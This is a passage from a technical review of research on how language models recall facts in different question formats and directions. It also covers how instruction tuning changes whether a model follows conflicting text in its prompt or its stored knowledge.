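The most direct remedy is to put the training text back in the prompt. *Latent learning* tested this with an "oracle", which always supplied at least one relevant document, usually among irrelevant ones. Models with the oracle did very well on the missing reversals and the missing codebook symbols. Irrelevant documents alone gave little benefit. A real search system would sometimes miss the right document, so these results show what retrieval could achieve at best.

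The models also had to learn how to use what the oracle retrieved. Without training documents in which earlier text helped with a later part in the required way, accuracy with the oracle was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even though relevant text was in the prompt throughout training.

Another remedy is to add the missing conclusions to the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also asked it to draw conclusions from a document, with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. Fine-tuning on these additions made the model about as good at reversing the celebrity descriptions as it was with the dataset in the prompt. On the animal articles, fine-tuning on them often worked better than putting the dataset in the prompt.

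Putting the added sentences in separate training examples helped. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns less from a statement if earlier text in the same example already makes it likely. The same effect could have weakened recall of the facts in Kim and colleagues' restated biographies. Splitting those documents at the paragraph break would be an easy test, but it would also remove the repetition from which a model learns to use information in its context.

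A third remedy is to let the model reason before it answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented categories. They then used reinforcement learning on one set only, rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. The model became much better at questions that required it to combine several facts, and on syllogisms it did about as well as with the whole dataset in its prompt. It did almost as well on the set not used for reinforcement learning. By contrast, adding conclusions to the training data for one set did not measurably help on the other.

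Reasoning helped less with reversals that no other fact could support. On the celebrity dataset, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model did better, but remained well below the result with the dataset in the prompt. In one successful answer, it named celebrities and recalled each one's description until it found a match. This method uses only forward recall, and it is practical here because the dataset has 120 names and Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce them at random. With millions of possible answers, a model would need another way to narrow the search.

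### Does training in both directions create one fact?

Some training methods let a model use the text on both sides of a missing word. Masked language modelling does this by hiding words and training the model to fill them in. A left-to-right model can get similar practice if a copy of the sentence with some words hidden comes before the complete sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested both methods on facts that the training text gave in only one direction. In "Plato taught Aristotle", they call Plato the source.

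| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training gave reversal scores near zero. The last column shows that the two methods work only if the model sometimes has to predict the source. Hiding "Plato" in "Plato taught Aristotle" trains the model to get from Aristotle to Plato, which is what the reverse question requires. The methods therefore succeed largely because they train the reverse direction directly. The model still has to generalise to the different word order of the test question, and the 16.7% for nonsense comparisons shows that it can fail to do so.

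Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had a single representation of each fact. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could recognise a reversal from the difference between these two states. With the left-to-right method, it could not distinguish that difference from the one between two unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

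They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is consistent with that, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated link. The comparison between the two methods is also imperfect because, except on simple reversals, the masked model was a 340-million-parameter BERT and the left-to-right model was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

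### One fact in six formats

A model may be able to use a fact in one kind of question but not in another, even when the fact isn't reversed. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The facts included capitals, company headquarters and the instruments musicians play. They tested each fact in six formats: an unfinished sentence, a gap to fill, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a question asking for the incorrect option, and a statement to judge true or false.

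They define co-emergence differently from Kim and colleagues, who use the word for learning recall and reading from the same text. Here it means that a fact becomes available in different formats together. If all the formats draw on one shared store, then

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, t̄), E(·, t) )

E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t. E(f, t̄) is the first at which it reliably retrieves f in any other format, and E(·, t) is the first at which it reliably retrieves at least 25% of the facts in format t. "Reliably" means that the first token of the right answer has an average probability above 0.6 over ten wordings, after adjusting for guessing.

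Suppose the model can answer an open question about the capital of France from checkpoint 30, and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 45. A shared store predicts that it will get the multiple-choice question about France right by checkpoint 45. If it does so only at checkpoint 60, the prediction has failed. (These checkpoint numbers are made up.)

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. The failure rate was 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. Changing the probability threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly affected the smaller model's failure rate, but lowered the larger model's to 44.7% and 33.5%, respectively.

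These failures do not by themselves rule out a shared store. A fact could at first be stored strongly enough for the model to recognise the answer but not to produce it. If the open-question format already worked for better-learned facts, this fact would count as a failure even though both formats used the same store. The direction of the failures fits this explanation. Facts that had emerged in a format that requires choosing or judging emerged on time in other formats in only 3–42% of cases, leaving aside true-or-false statements. For facts that had emerged in a format that requires producing the answer, the range was 40–90%.

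Elhelo and colleagues ran a statistical test that partly addresses this objection. If the probability of a right answer depended only on how well the model knew the fact and how well it handled the format, the log-probability should be roughly a number for the fact plus a number for the format. The data did not fit this pattern at any checkpoint. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation. This is better evidence that the formats differ in more than difficulty. However, a well-known fact has a probability close to 1 in every format, while a weaker one has more room to vary. This ceiling could produce some of the effect even if all the formats draw on a shared store.

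### Switching off one format

Elhelo and colleagues also searched for the parts of finished models that supported each combination of fact and format. For each one, they trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The set had to pass three tests:

- Necessity: switching the set off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Sufficiency: when placeholder letters replace "France" in the question, restoring the set's activity from the original question brings back the right answer.
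- Specificity: neither change has much effect on other facts in the same format, or on the same fact in other formats.

When OLMo-2-7B was tested on official languages, switching off the selected parts cut accuracy by 29–89% on the intended combination of fact and format, and by at most 8% on other combinations. Restoring the parts' activity recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The tests used wordings not used to train the masks, and results were similar across four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

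The results show that the same fact depends on partly different components in different formats. It is less clear whether the model stores the fact several times, because the search penalised any set of components that affected other formats and so favoured sets that avoided shared components where possible. The model might store the fact once and use the selected components to retrieve it in different formats. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways the masks do not capture.

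Some formats showed more sharing than others. Formats that require choosing or judging averaged 0.21, and those that require producing an answer averaged 0.11, on a scale where 0 means that a mask removes its target completely and harms nothing else.

When a model reasons before answering, it seems to use several of these routes. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts for a question's own format cut accuracy on the locations of landmarks by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set of parts for a different format cut accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11–31% when it reasoned first. This could help explain why models such as GPT-5 can recall some facts only after writing intermediate text.

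### Learning how to retrieve a fact before learning it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated a failure to learn a fact from a failure to retrieve it in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented capitals. One copy saw them only as statements, while the other also saw them in four more forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals, averaged over eight runs.

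| Request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well (first row). Training the statement-only copy on these facts for four times as long left its score in the last row at zero. The difference must come from what the other copy had learned before any of the new facts appeared.

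The 97.7% is less surprising than it looks because the request "- Capital of X:" differs from one of the five training forms only by a dash at the start. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" improved much less, and they were the two forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier training. The copy had mostly learned to retrieve capitals after familiar endings rather than after any reasonable request.

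What the model learned about those endings did not depend on the facts being true. Earlier training that gave every country the wrong capital still raised the average score on the last two requests from 1.2% to 68.1%. Training on currencies raised it to 94.4%, although the test asked about capitals.

Jang and colleagues then took the statement-only copy and replaced its internal state after "- Capital of X:", just before the answer, with the state after "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. States taken from a question about another country (95.1%) or about a currency (94.6%) worked almost as well. The replacement therefore could not have supplied the answer, which means the fact was already in the weights and the model had failed to retrieve it.

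Much of the effect came from a single direction in the internal state. Adding it raised accuracy on the same request to 92.1%. In another experiment, the researchers shifted the state while training the model on the new facts, but kept the text as "The capital of X is Y". They then removed the shift and tested the model with "The capital of X:". Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% when they trained without a shift and 10.0% when they trained with a random one. The state in which a model learns a fact therefore affects which requests can later retrieve it.

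This result is evidence against the idea that each format always needs its own copy of a fact. The model learned the capitals from one kind of sentence, and a small change let it use them to answer another kind of request. The result is compatible with the masking experiments. Those experiments tested facts that had probably appeared in many forms during pretraining and that models could already use in every format. Such facts might have several encodings even if one would be enough.

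The failure may also be less severe in models with broader training. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the request with the dash 60.3% of the time after training on statements alone, presumably because it already knew more about such forms. But size does not guarantee that a model can use what it can recall. In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) collected facts that older models could recall and trained the models to pick the sentence that stated each fact correctly. Larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, recalled more facts but still could not use all the facts they recalled in this task.

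### When examples have to select the fact

In a prompt such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", the model has to infer from the examples which fact about Kenya to recall from its weights. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual recall and tests whether pretraining alone produces it.

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial documents, each about one of 256 subjects with eight kinds of attribute. A run of filler tokens before each attribute indicated its type. The model learned to recall the facts in this form, but its accuracy was near zero on lists of examples without the filler.

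They then fine-tuned the model on such lists for half of the subjects, and it learned to answer for the other half too. This also worked when the fine-tuning lists had one to five filler tokens before each attribute, even though the test had none. The fine-tuning text did not contain the other subjects' facts, so the model must have learned a new way to reach facts it already had.

A simplified model shows how this can work. One attention head raises the score of every attribute of the type in the examples. Another lowers the score of every attribute that does not belong to the subject. Together they give each candidate answer a score of

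(1 if it has the right type) + (1 if it belongs to the subject) − 1

If the examples are people and their birthplaces, and the last name is Odalys Wren Tarkington, then Tarkington's birthplace, "Tampere", scores 1. Tarkington's major and another person's birthplace each score 0, and another person's major scores −1. Fine-tuning needs to teach the first head to infer the type from the examples, but it can leave the second head's stored facts unchanged.

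This may take very little training. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues started with a model that already stored the facts and fine-tuned only its attention. They proved that the number of training sequences needed grows very slowly, in proportion to a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight sequences were often enough. Their task is harder than Vasudeva and colleagues' in one respect, because different relations can have the same answers. Leiden could be where someone was born or where they work, so the model has to process each person and city together, whereas in Vasudeva and colleagues' task the attribute alone reveals its type. However, Huang and colleagues' training also supplied the correct relation as an intermediate step, and without it their simplified model could not exceed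 an accuracy of one third.

The finding that pretraining alone does not teach contextual recall depends on what the pretraining text contains. In these artificial documents, the filler text always showed which attribute came next, and no document listed the same attribute for several subjects. Web pages contain many lists and tables that give one attribute for several subjects, so a model trained on web pages could learn contextual recall during pretraining. Adding some lists to the artificial documents would show how few a model needs to learn it.

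### What a single score can show

A closed-book score measures recall for a particular kind of question. If Jang and colleagues had tested the statement-only copy with "- Capital of X:" alone, they would have concluded that it had learned none of the capitals, although it could state 99.5% of them after a different request. The less the questions resemble the training text, the less a low score reveals about what the weights hold. A high score also applies only to the form of question that produced it. Models that recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test may be unable to produce it without the options, and models that can complete "Plato taught" may be unable to answer who taught Aristotle.

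The experiments with longer training windows used multiple-choice questions for their closed-book tests, so the lower scores could partly reflect a change in how well the models handled that format. Testing the same facts with open questions and unfinished sentences would help separate this from a loss of stored knowledge. Letting the model reason first would show whether it can reach the facts indirectly, but would no longer measure direct recall.

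Reading comprehension scores are an even weaker predictor of recall. A model that answers every question about a passage in its prompt, including reversals, may answer only some of them after training on that passage. A developer choosing between fine-tuning a model on company documents and putting them in the prompt therefore cannot rely on a reading score to predict the result of fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the same unfinished sentences to test recall and use of context. This makes the comparison fair for that form of question, but it doesn't show when either ability would emerge with another form. Recall might appear earlier if the model only had to choose the right city from a list. If the question asked which person was born on a given date, recall would probably be delayed much more than reading the answer from the context, because the biographies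 in training always start with the name. Testing each checkpoint with several forms of question and in both directions, with and without the supporting paragraph, would show how much the order in which the abilities emerge depends on the question.

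## How instruction tuning changes which source a model follows

A model may recall that Tarkington was born in Tampere when the prompt says she was born in Leiden. It can follow the wrong source, either by repeating an outdated fact when the prompt contains the new one or by accepting an error that its stored knowledge could have corrected. Pretraining on text with some errors and uneven coverage makes the choice depend on the model's confidence. Developers then usually train the base model on examples of requests and good answers. This instruction tuning can greatly change which source the model follows, but the direction of the change differs between experiments.

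### Results that point in different directions

Kim and colleagues repeated their test with false capitals on versions of Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B tuned on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and answers. After tuning, the share of answers that gave the true capital fell from 86.8% to 18.3% for Pythia and from 55.1% to 21.4% for Olmo. The models gave the false capitals from the prompt instead.

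*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite shift. They tested base and tuned versions of three newer models on false claims about, for example, which sport an athlete plays. Each claim appeared both as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," and as a short passage with invented evidence, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA. The table gives the share of conflicts in which each model followed the false text.

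| Model | False text | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | capital | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo-7B | capital | 38.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | single sentence | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | single sentence | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | single sentence | 87.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | passage | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | passage | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | passage | 99.7% | 99.2% |

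A third pattern appears when researchers test a model repeatedly during tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral 7B on the instruction datasets Tulu, Alpaca and UltraChat, and tested them every 50 steps. Some tests used biographies with the names changed, so that Enrico Fermi painted the *Mona Lisa*. Others described invented events, such as an earthquake that moves Afghanistan's capital from Kabul to Herat. The rest asked the model to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

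Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on the prompt rose early in tuning and then fell, a pattern they call context-parametric inversion. When Llama 2 was tuned on the Tulu dataset, the share of answers that followed invented events in the prompt rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, and scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving as reliance on the prompt fell. Instructing the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

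Kim and colleagues tested models only before and after tuning, so they could have missed a rise and fall in between. Llama 2's overall reliance on the prompt went from about 30% to 60% and back to about 35%, which would look like a small shift towards the prompt from the endpoints alone. The directions of the two groups' results are therefore compatible, but the sizes still conflict. Both groups tuned Pythia-6.9B on Tulu and tested it on capitals, yet in Goyal and colleagues' run it followed the prompt less than about 65% of the time throughout. Goyal and colleagues put their false capitals in invented historical passages, and the two groups may have tuned for different lengths of time, but nobody has checked which difference matters.

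### Why reliance on the prompt rises and then falls

Suppose a tuning example contains the sentence "Emmy loved playing violin" and asks which instrument Emmy played. The model knows nothing about Emmy, so it needs the sentence. If the sentence is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the mixture of these two kinds of example:

1. At first the model does badly on examples like Emmy's. They produce most of the loss, so training shifts attention towards the passage.
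2. The model soon answers these examples well, and they have little further effect on the weights.
3. Some loss remains on examples like Einstein's. The model can reduce it by attending to the name, which retrieves a stored answer that it predicts more confidently than a copied one.
4. Attention therefore moves back towards names in general, including those in prompts that contradict what the model has stored.

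They analyse this in a one-layer model whose input is just a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". Apart from a constant, each example pushes attention from the subject to the context by

σ_c σ_s (1 − p)(g_c − g_s)

Here σ_c and σ_s are the shares of attention on the context and the subject, p is the probability of the right answer, and g_c and g_s are the scores that answer would get from the context alone and from the subject alone. The last bracket is positive if the model needs the context and negative if its stored answer is stronger. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how the balance between the context and the stored answer can change.

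| Stage and kind of example | Attention on context | p | g_c − g_s | Push towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, context needed | 50% | 0.44 | +4 | +0.56 |
| Start, answer known | 50% | 0.94 | −2 | −0.03 |
| Later, context needed | 99% | 0.85 | +4 | +0.006 |
| Later, answer known | 90% | 0.88 | −2 | −0.022 |

With equal numbers of each kind of example, training first moves attention strongly towards the context and later moves it slowly back. But the proof covers only two training steps, and it lets the first be as large as necessary to bring attention to the context near its maximum on the examples that need it. It therefore shows that such a mixture can cause a reversal, but not that ordinary tuning will.

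The same analysis implies that examples with no passage, which only ask for recall, strengthen the model's attention to the subject. It also implies that an example with a passage can become a recall example during training. If training changes what the model stores as well as where it attends, the model starts to memorise that Emmy played the violin and can then answer without the sentence.

Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiments are better evidence than the proof. They removed the 5% of Alpaca that mentioned countries or capitals, in case the model was relearning those facts. Reliance on the prompt still fell in the test on capitals. It also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a passage or other input, about 30% of the data. Even tuning on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word, made reliance on the prompt rise and then fall.

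When the training data left out the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the passage, reliance on the prompt barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall with SQuAD. The smaller dataset can't be the reason, because removing 70% of Alpaca had not helped. So to teach a model to rely on passages, a training passage must contain the right answer, and the model must need it to predict that answer.

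Other remedies worked only in part. Goyal and colleagues added training examples in which the passage contradicted a known fact and the expected answer followed the passage. When the number of added examples equalled 10% of the Alpaca dataset, the model did much better on the altered biographies but no better on the quotations, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that control where attention goes helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or quotations. That each remedy helped on some tests but not others suggests that reliance on the prompt is not one general tendency.

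### What the tuning examples reward

If this explanation is right, the effect of tuning should depend heavily on what the examples contain. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* by tuning Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 29,000 examples, either with or without relevant passages. The models tuned with passages scored 4 to 6 points higher than those tuned without them, on average, across 11 tests that supplied a passage, and 12 to 21 points higher on one test whose passages contradicted stored facts. Like the Qwen3 models fine-tuned on relevant documents, they did worse when the test supplied no passage.

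That weakness could again mean that the models had stored less or had become worse at recall. To investigate, Lee and colleagues made a version of the tuning data with false answers and matching passages. Models tuned on it without the passages memorised more of the false answers and forgot more of the true ones than models tuned with the passages. Unlike the Qwen3 tests, this one covered facts in the tuning data, so it is fairly direct evidence that a helpful passage reduces what a model stores from an example.

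Whether the training loss includes the passage also affects how well the model uses each source. Lee and colleagues counted only errors in the answer. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), which describes the same way of tuning with passages, also tried counting errors in predicting the passage. This strengthened recall from the weights but worsened the use of passages, presumably because training now rewarded memorising them.

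The length of examples seems to matter too. *When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning on long examples makes a model favour knowledge in the prompt, tuning on short ones makes it favour knowledge in its weights, and mixing the two reduces the bias. The effect of length may partly reflect how often the examples contain useful text, because relevance made a difference in the Qwen3 experiments even when length was fixed. The paper also found that tuning on long examples improved performance on short tasks, whereas long windows in pretraining often worsen it.

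*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples requiring the model to use a passage in the prompt were rare in all three public instruction datasets it examined, and suggests that models learn from this to give less weight to the user's text. It also found that tuned models lost some of their ability to extract information from a passage when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Models used passages better when a special token marked the context-dependent examples during tuning and was added again in tests.

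Kim and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment on tuning data, using small models and biographies of invented people. A model pretrained on skewed biographies with 1% errors followed its weights when it was confident, but did so less often after further training on biographies without errors. Another model, pretrained on biographies without errors, nearly always followed the prompt. After further training on biographies with 1%, 5% or 10% errors, it followed its weights more often, especially for facts it was confident about, and the increase was larger at higher error rates. This further training used only 1,000 people and 500 steps, a small fraction of the pretraining.

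These results fit the calculation for pretraining, in which the weights are the better source when the model's confidence exceeds one minus the error rate. Kim and colleagues suggest clean tuning data for models that will read curated legal or medical databases, and tuning data with added errors for models that will read web search results. Adding errors could make models worse at reading. In pretraining on skewed text, raising the error rate from 1% to 10% cut accuracy in reading about unseen people from 84.0% to 57.4%. The tuning results show which source the models preferred, but not whether they became worse at reading.

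Training on accurate passages moved Kim and colleagues' models towards the prompt, but eventually moved Goyal and colleagues' models away from it. This difference may depend on which source predicts the answer in the training examples. Most people in Kim and colleagues' clean, skewed biographies appeared rarely, so the answer often had to come from the paragraph, whereas many Alpaca passages repeated information already in Llama 2's weights.

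| Tuning example | Better source for the expected answer | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Passage gives a fact the model doesn't know | prompt | towards the prompt |
| Passage contradicts a known fact, and the answer follows the passage | prompt | towards the prompt |
| Passage repeats a known fact | either, often the weights | towards the weights late in tuning |
| No passage | weights | towards the weights |
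| Passage contains an error, and the answer is true | weights | towards the weights |

### The form of the conflict

The tuning data alone may not explain why Pandere and colleagues' tuned models rejected single false sentences but accepted passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies of knowledge conflicts have mixed up different situations. If a model only sees one document that contradicts its knowledge, the document's quality should matter most, but if the model has already stated its own answer, the strength of its stored knowledge should. An instruction about which source to use should outweigh both.

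Jeripity Venkata tested five tuned models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The conflicting information was one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When the sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then saw the sentence, the rates were 85.1% and 84.0%. In a separate test, the five models nearly always followed the sentence when told to use only the document, but did so 6–71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

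When the models gave an answer, stored knowledge had the predicted effect. The odds of following the false sentence fell by 31–40% with each 2.7-fold increase in the film or book's monthly Wikipedia views, a rough measure of how often it appeared in training. Tests on famous and obscure facts can therefore give quite different results for the same model.

The account also fits the effect of Pandere and colleagues' passages. Jeripity Venkata also uses text quality to explain an older disagreement between two studies. Longpre and colleagues' models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time when one name in a real passage was false, while models in a later study accepted fluent, purpose-written passages about 96% of the time. But the two studies used different models, so text quality may not fully explain the difference.

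But length alone cannot explain why Pandere and colleagues' tuned models rejected single sentences. Jeripity Venkata's false texts were also single sentences with no evidence, and tuned models accepted nearly all of them. Even for the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

The text after the false sentence may matter more. Pandere and colleagues repeated the sentence but left it unfinished: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". An induction head can complete this by copying, without using the first sentence as information about Messi, which could be why the base models followed the false sentence so often. The longer passages ended with a question and the start of an answer, and they stated the false claim three to five times, so the two forms differed in format and repetition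 as well as in evidence.

Tuning might weaken a model's habit of continuing a repeated sentence while strengthening its use of the prompt to answer questions. This conjecture would explain both the fall in Pandere and colleagues' results and the rise in those of Kim and colleagues, whose prompts used a question-and-answer format. We could test it by giving the same base and tuned models either one false sentence or a whole passage, followed by either an unfinished sentence or a question.

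Such a test should also vary the chat template. Pandere and colleagues left it out so that the base and tuned models would receive identical input, but people normally use tuned models with it. If the template makes models use the prompt less, as it did in the 2024 work, their results may understate how often tuned models rely on their weights in ordinary use. Commercial chat models used the prompt at high rates in Jeripity Venkata's tests, which suggests that the template doesn't have this effect on every model.

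The models and their tuning data could still account for some of the disagreement. Pandere and colleagues used versions tuned by the models' developers, who trained them on more than instruction examples and have not made all the data public. Kim and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues used older base models and public datasets. Running Pandere and colleagues' prompts on Pythia before and after tuning on Tulu would show whether the fall depends on the developers' training. Jeripity Venkata's tests can't show this because they included no base models.

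The kind of fact tested is another possible explanation. Athletes and their sports made up 61–70% of Pandere and colleagues' questions, while Kim and colleagues asked only about capitals. None of the experiments tracks a modern model's reliance on the prompt throughout post-training, so it is unclear whether that reliance still rises and then falls, as Goyal and colleagues saw.

### The same heads at different strengths

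Tuning could change a model's choice by building new circuits or by changing how strongly existing ones act. To compare these possibilities, Pandere and colleagues ranked the attention heads in each model by how much a small change in a head's output changed the relative scores of the false answer in the prompt and the true one. The base and tuned versions shared eight or nine of their ten most influential heads when the false text was a single sentence, and eight to ten when it was a passage. Only two or three heads in each model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring stored knowledge.

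The connections between parts changed more. Of the 50 most influential connections in each base model, 38 stayed in the top 50 after tuning in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of an existing circuit, though they leave open how much it also changes the connections in Gemma and Qwen.

To check that the heads affect the answer, they replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the prompt with their average values. The table shows how much less often the models then followed a single false sentence. The figures in brackets, which are not in the paper, give each fall as a share of the original rate.

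| Model | Fall in base model | Fall in tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 points (46%) | 10 points (38%) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41 points (64%) | 12 points (55%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83 points (95%) | 34 points (92%) |

Doing the same to random heads in the upper half of the network had almost no effect on average. The rate fell by far fewer percentage points in the tuned models, but those models followed the false sentence less often to begin with. As a share of the original rate, the drop was similar before and after tuning, which suggests that the same heads carry most of the prompt's influence in both cases.

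Kim and colleagues changed the preference of a model that could already recall facts from its weights and read them from the prompt with 500 steps of further training, which also makes it less likely that tuning builds new circuits. If tuning mostly adjusts existing heads, methods that steer a base model by strengthening or weakening those heads should often work on the tuned version too, though they may need different settings. When Kim and colleagues doubled the strength of the heads that read the prompt, their model pretrained on text with errors still mostly followed its weights, while their model pretrained on clean text mostly followed the prompt with those heads at normal strength.

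Finding the same heads in both versions does not show where tuning made the change. A head can act more weakly because its own weights changed or because earlier layers send it different information. The heads that Pandere and colleagues studied are mainly in the upper half of the model, but they cite earlier work in which instruction tuning mostly changed the lower and middle layers. Tuning could therefore leave these heads largely unchanged and alter the information they receive. Swapping the heads between the base and tuned models would help locate the change.
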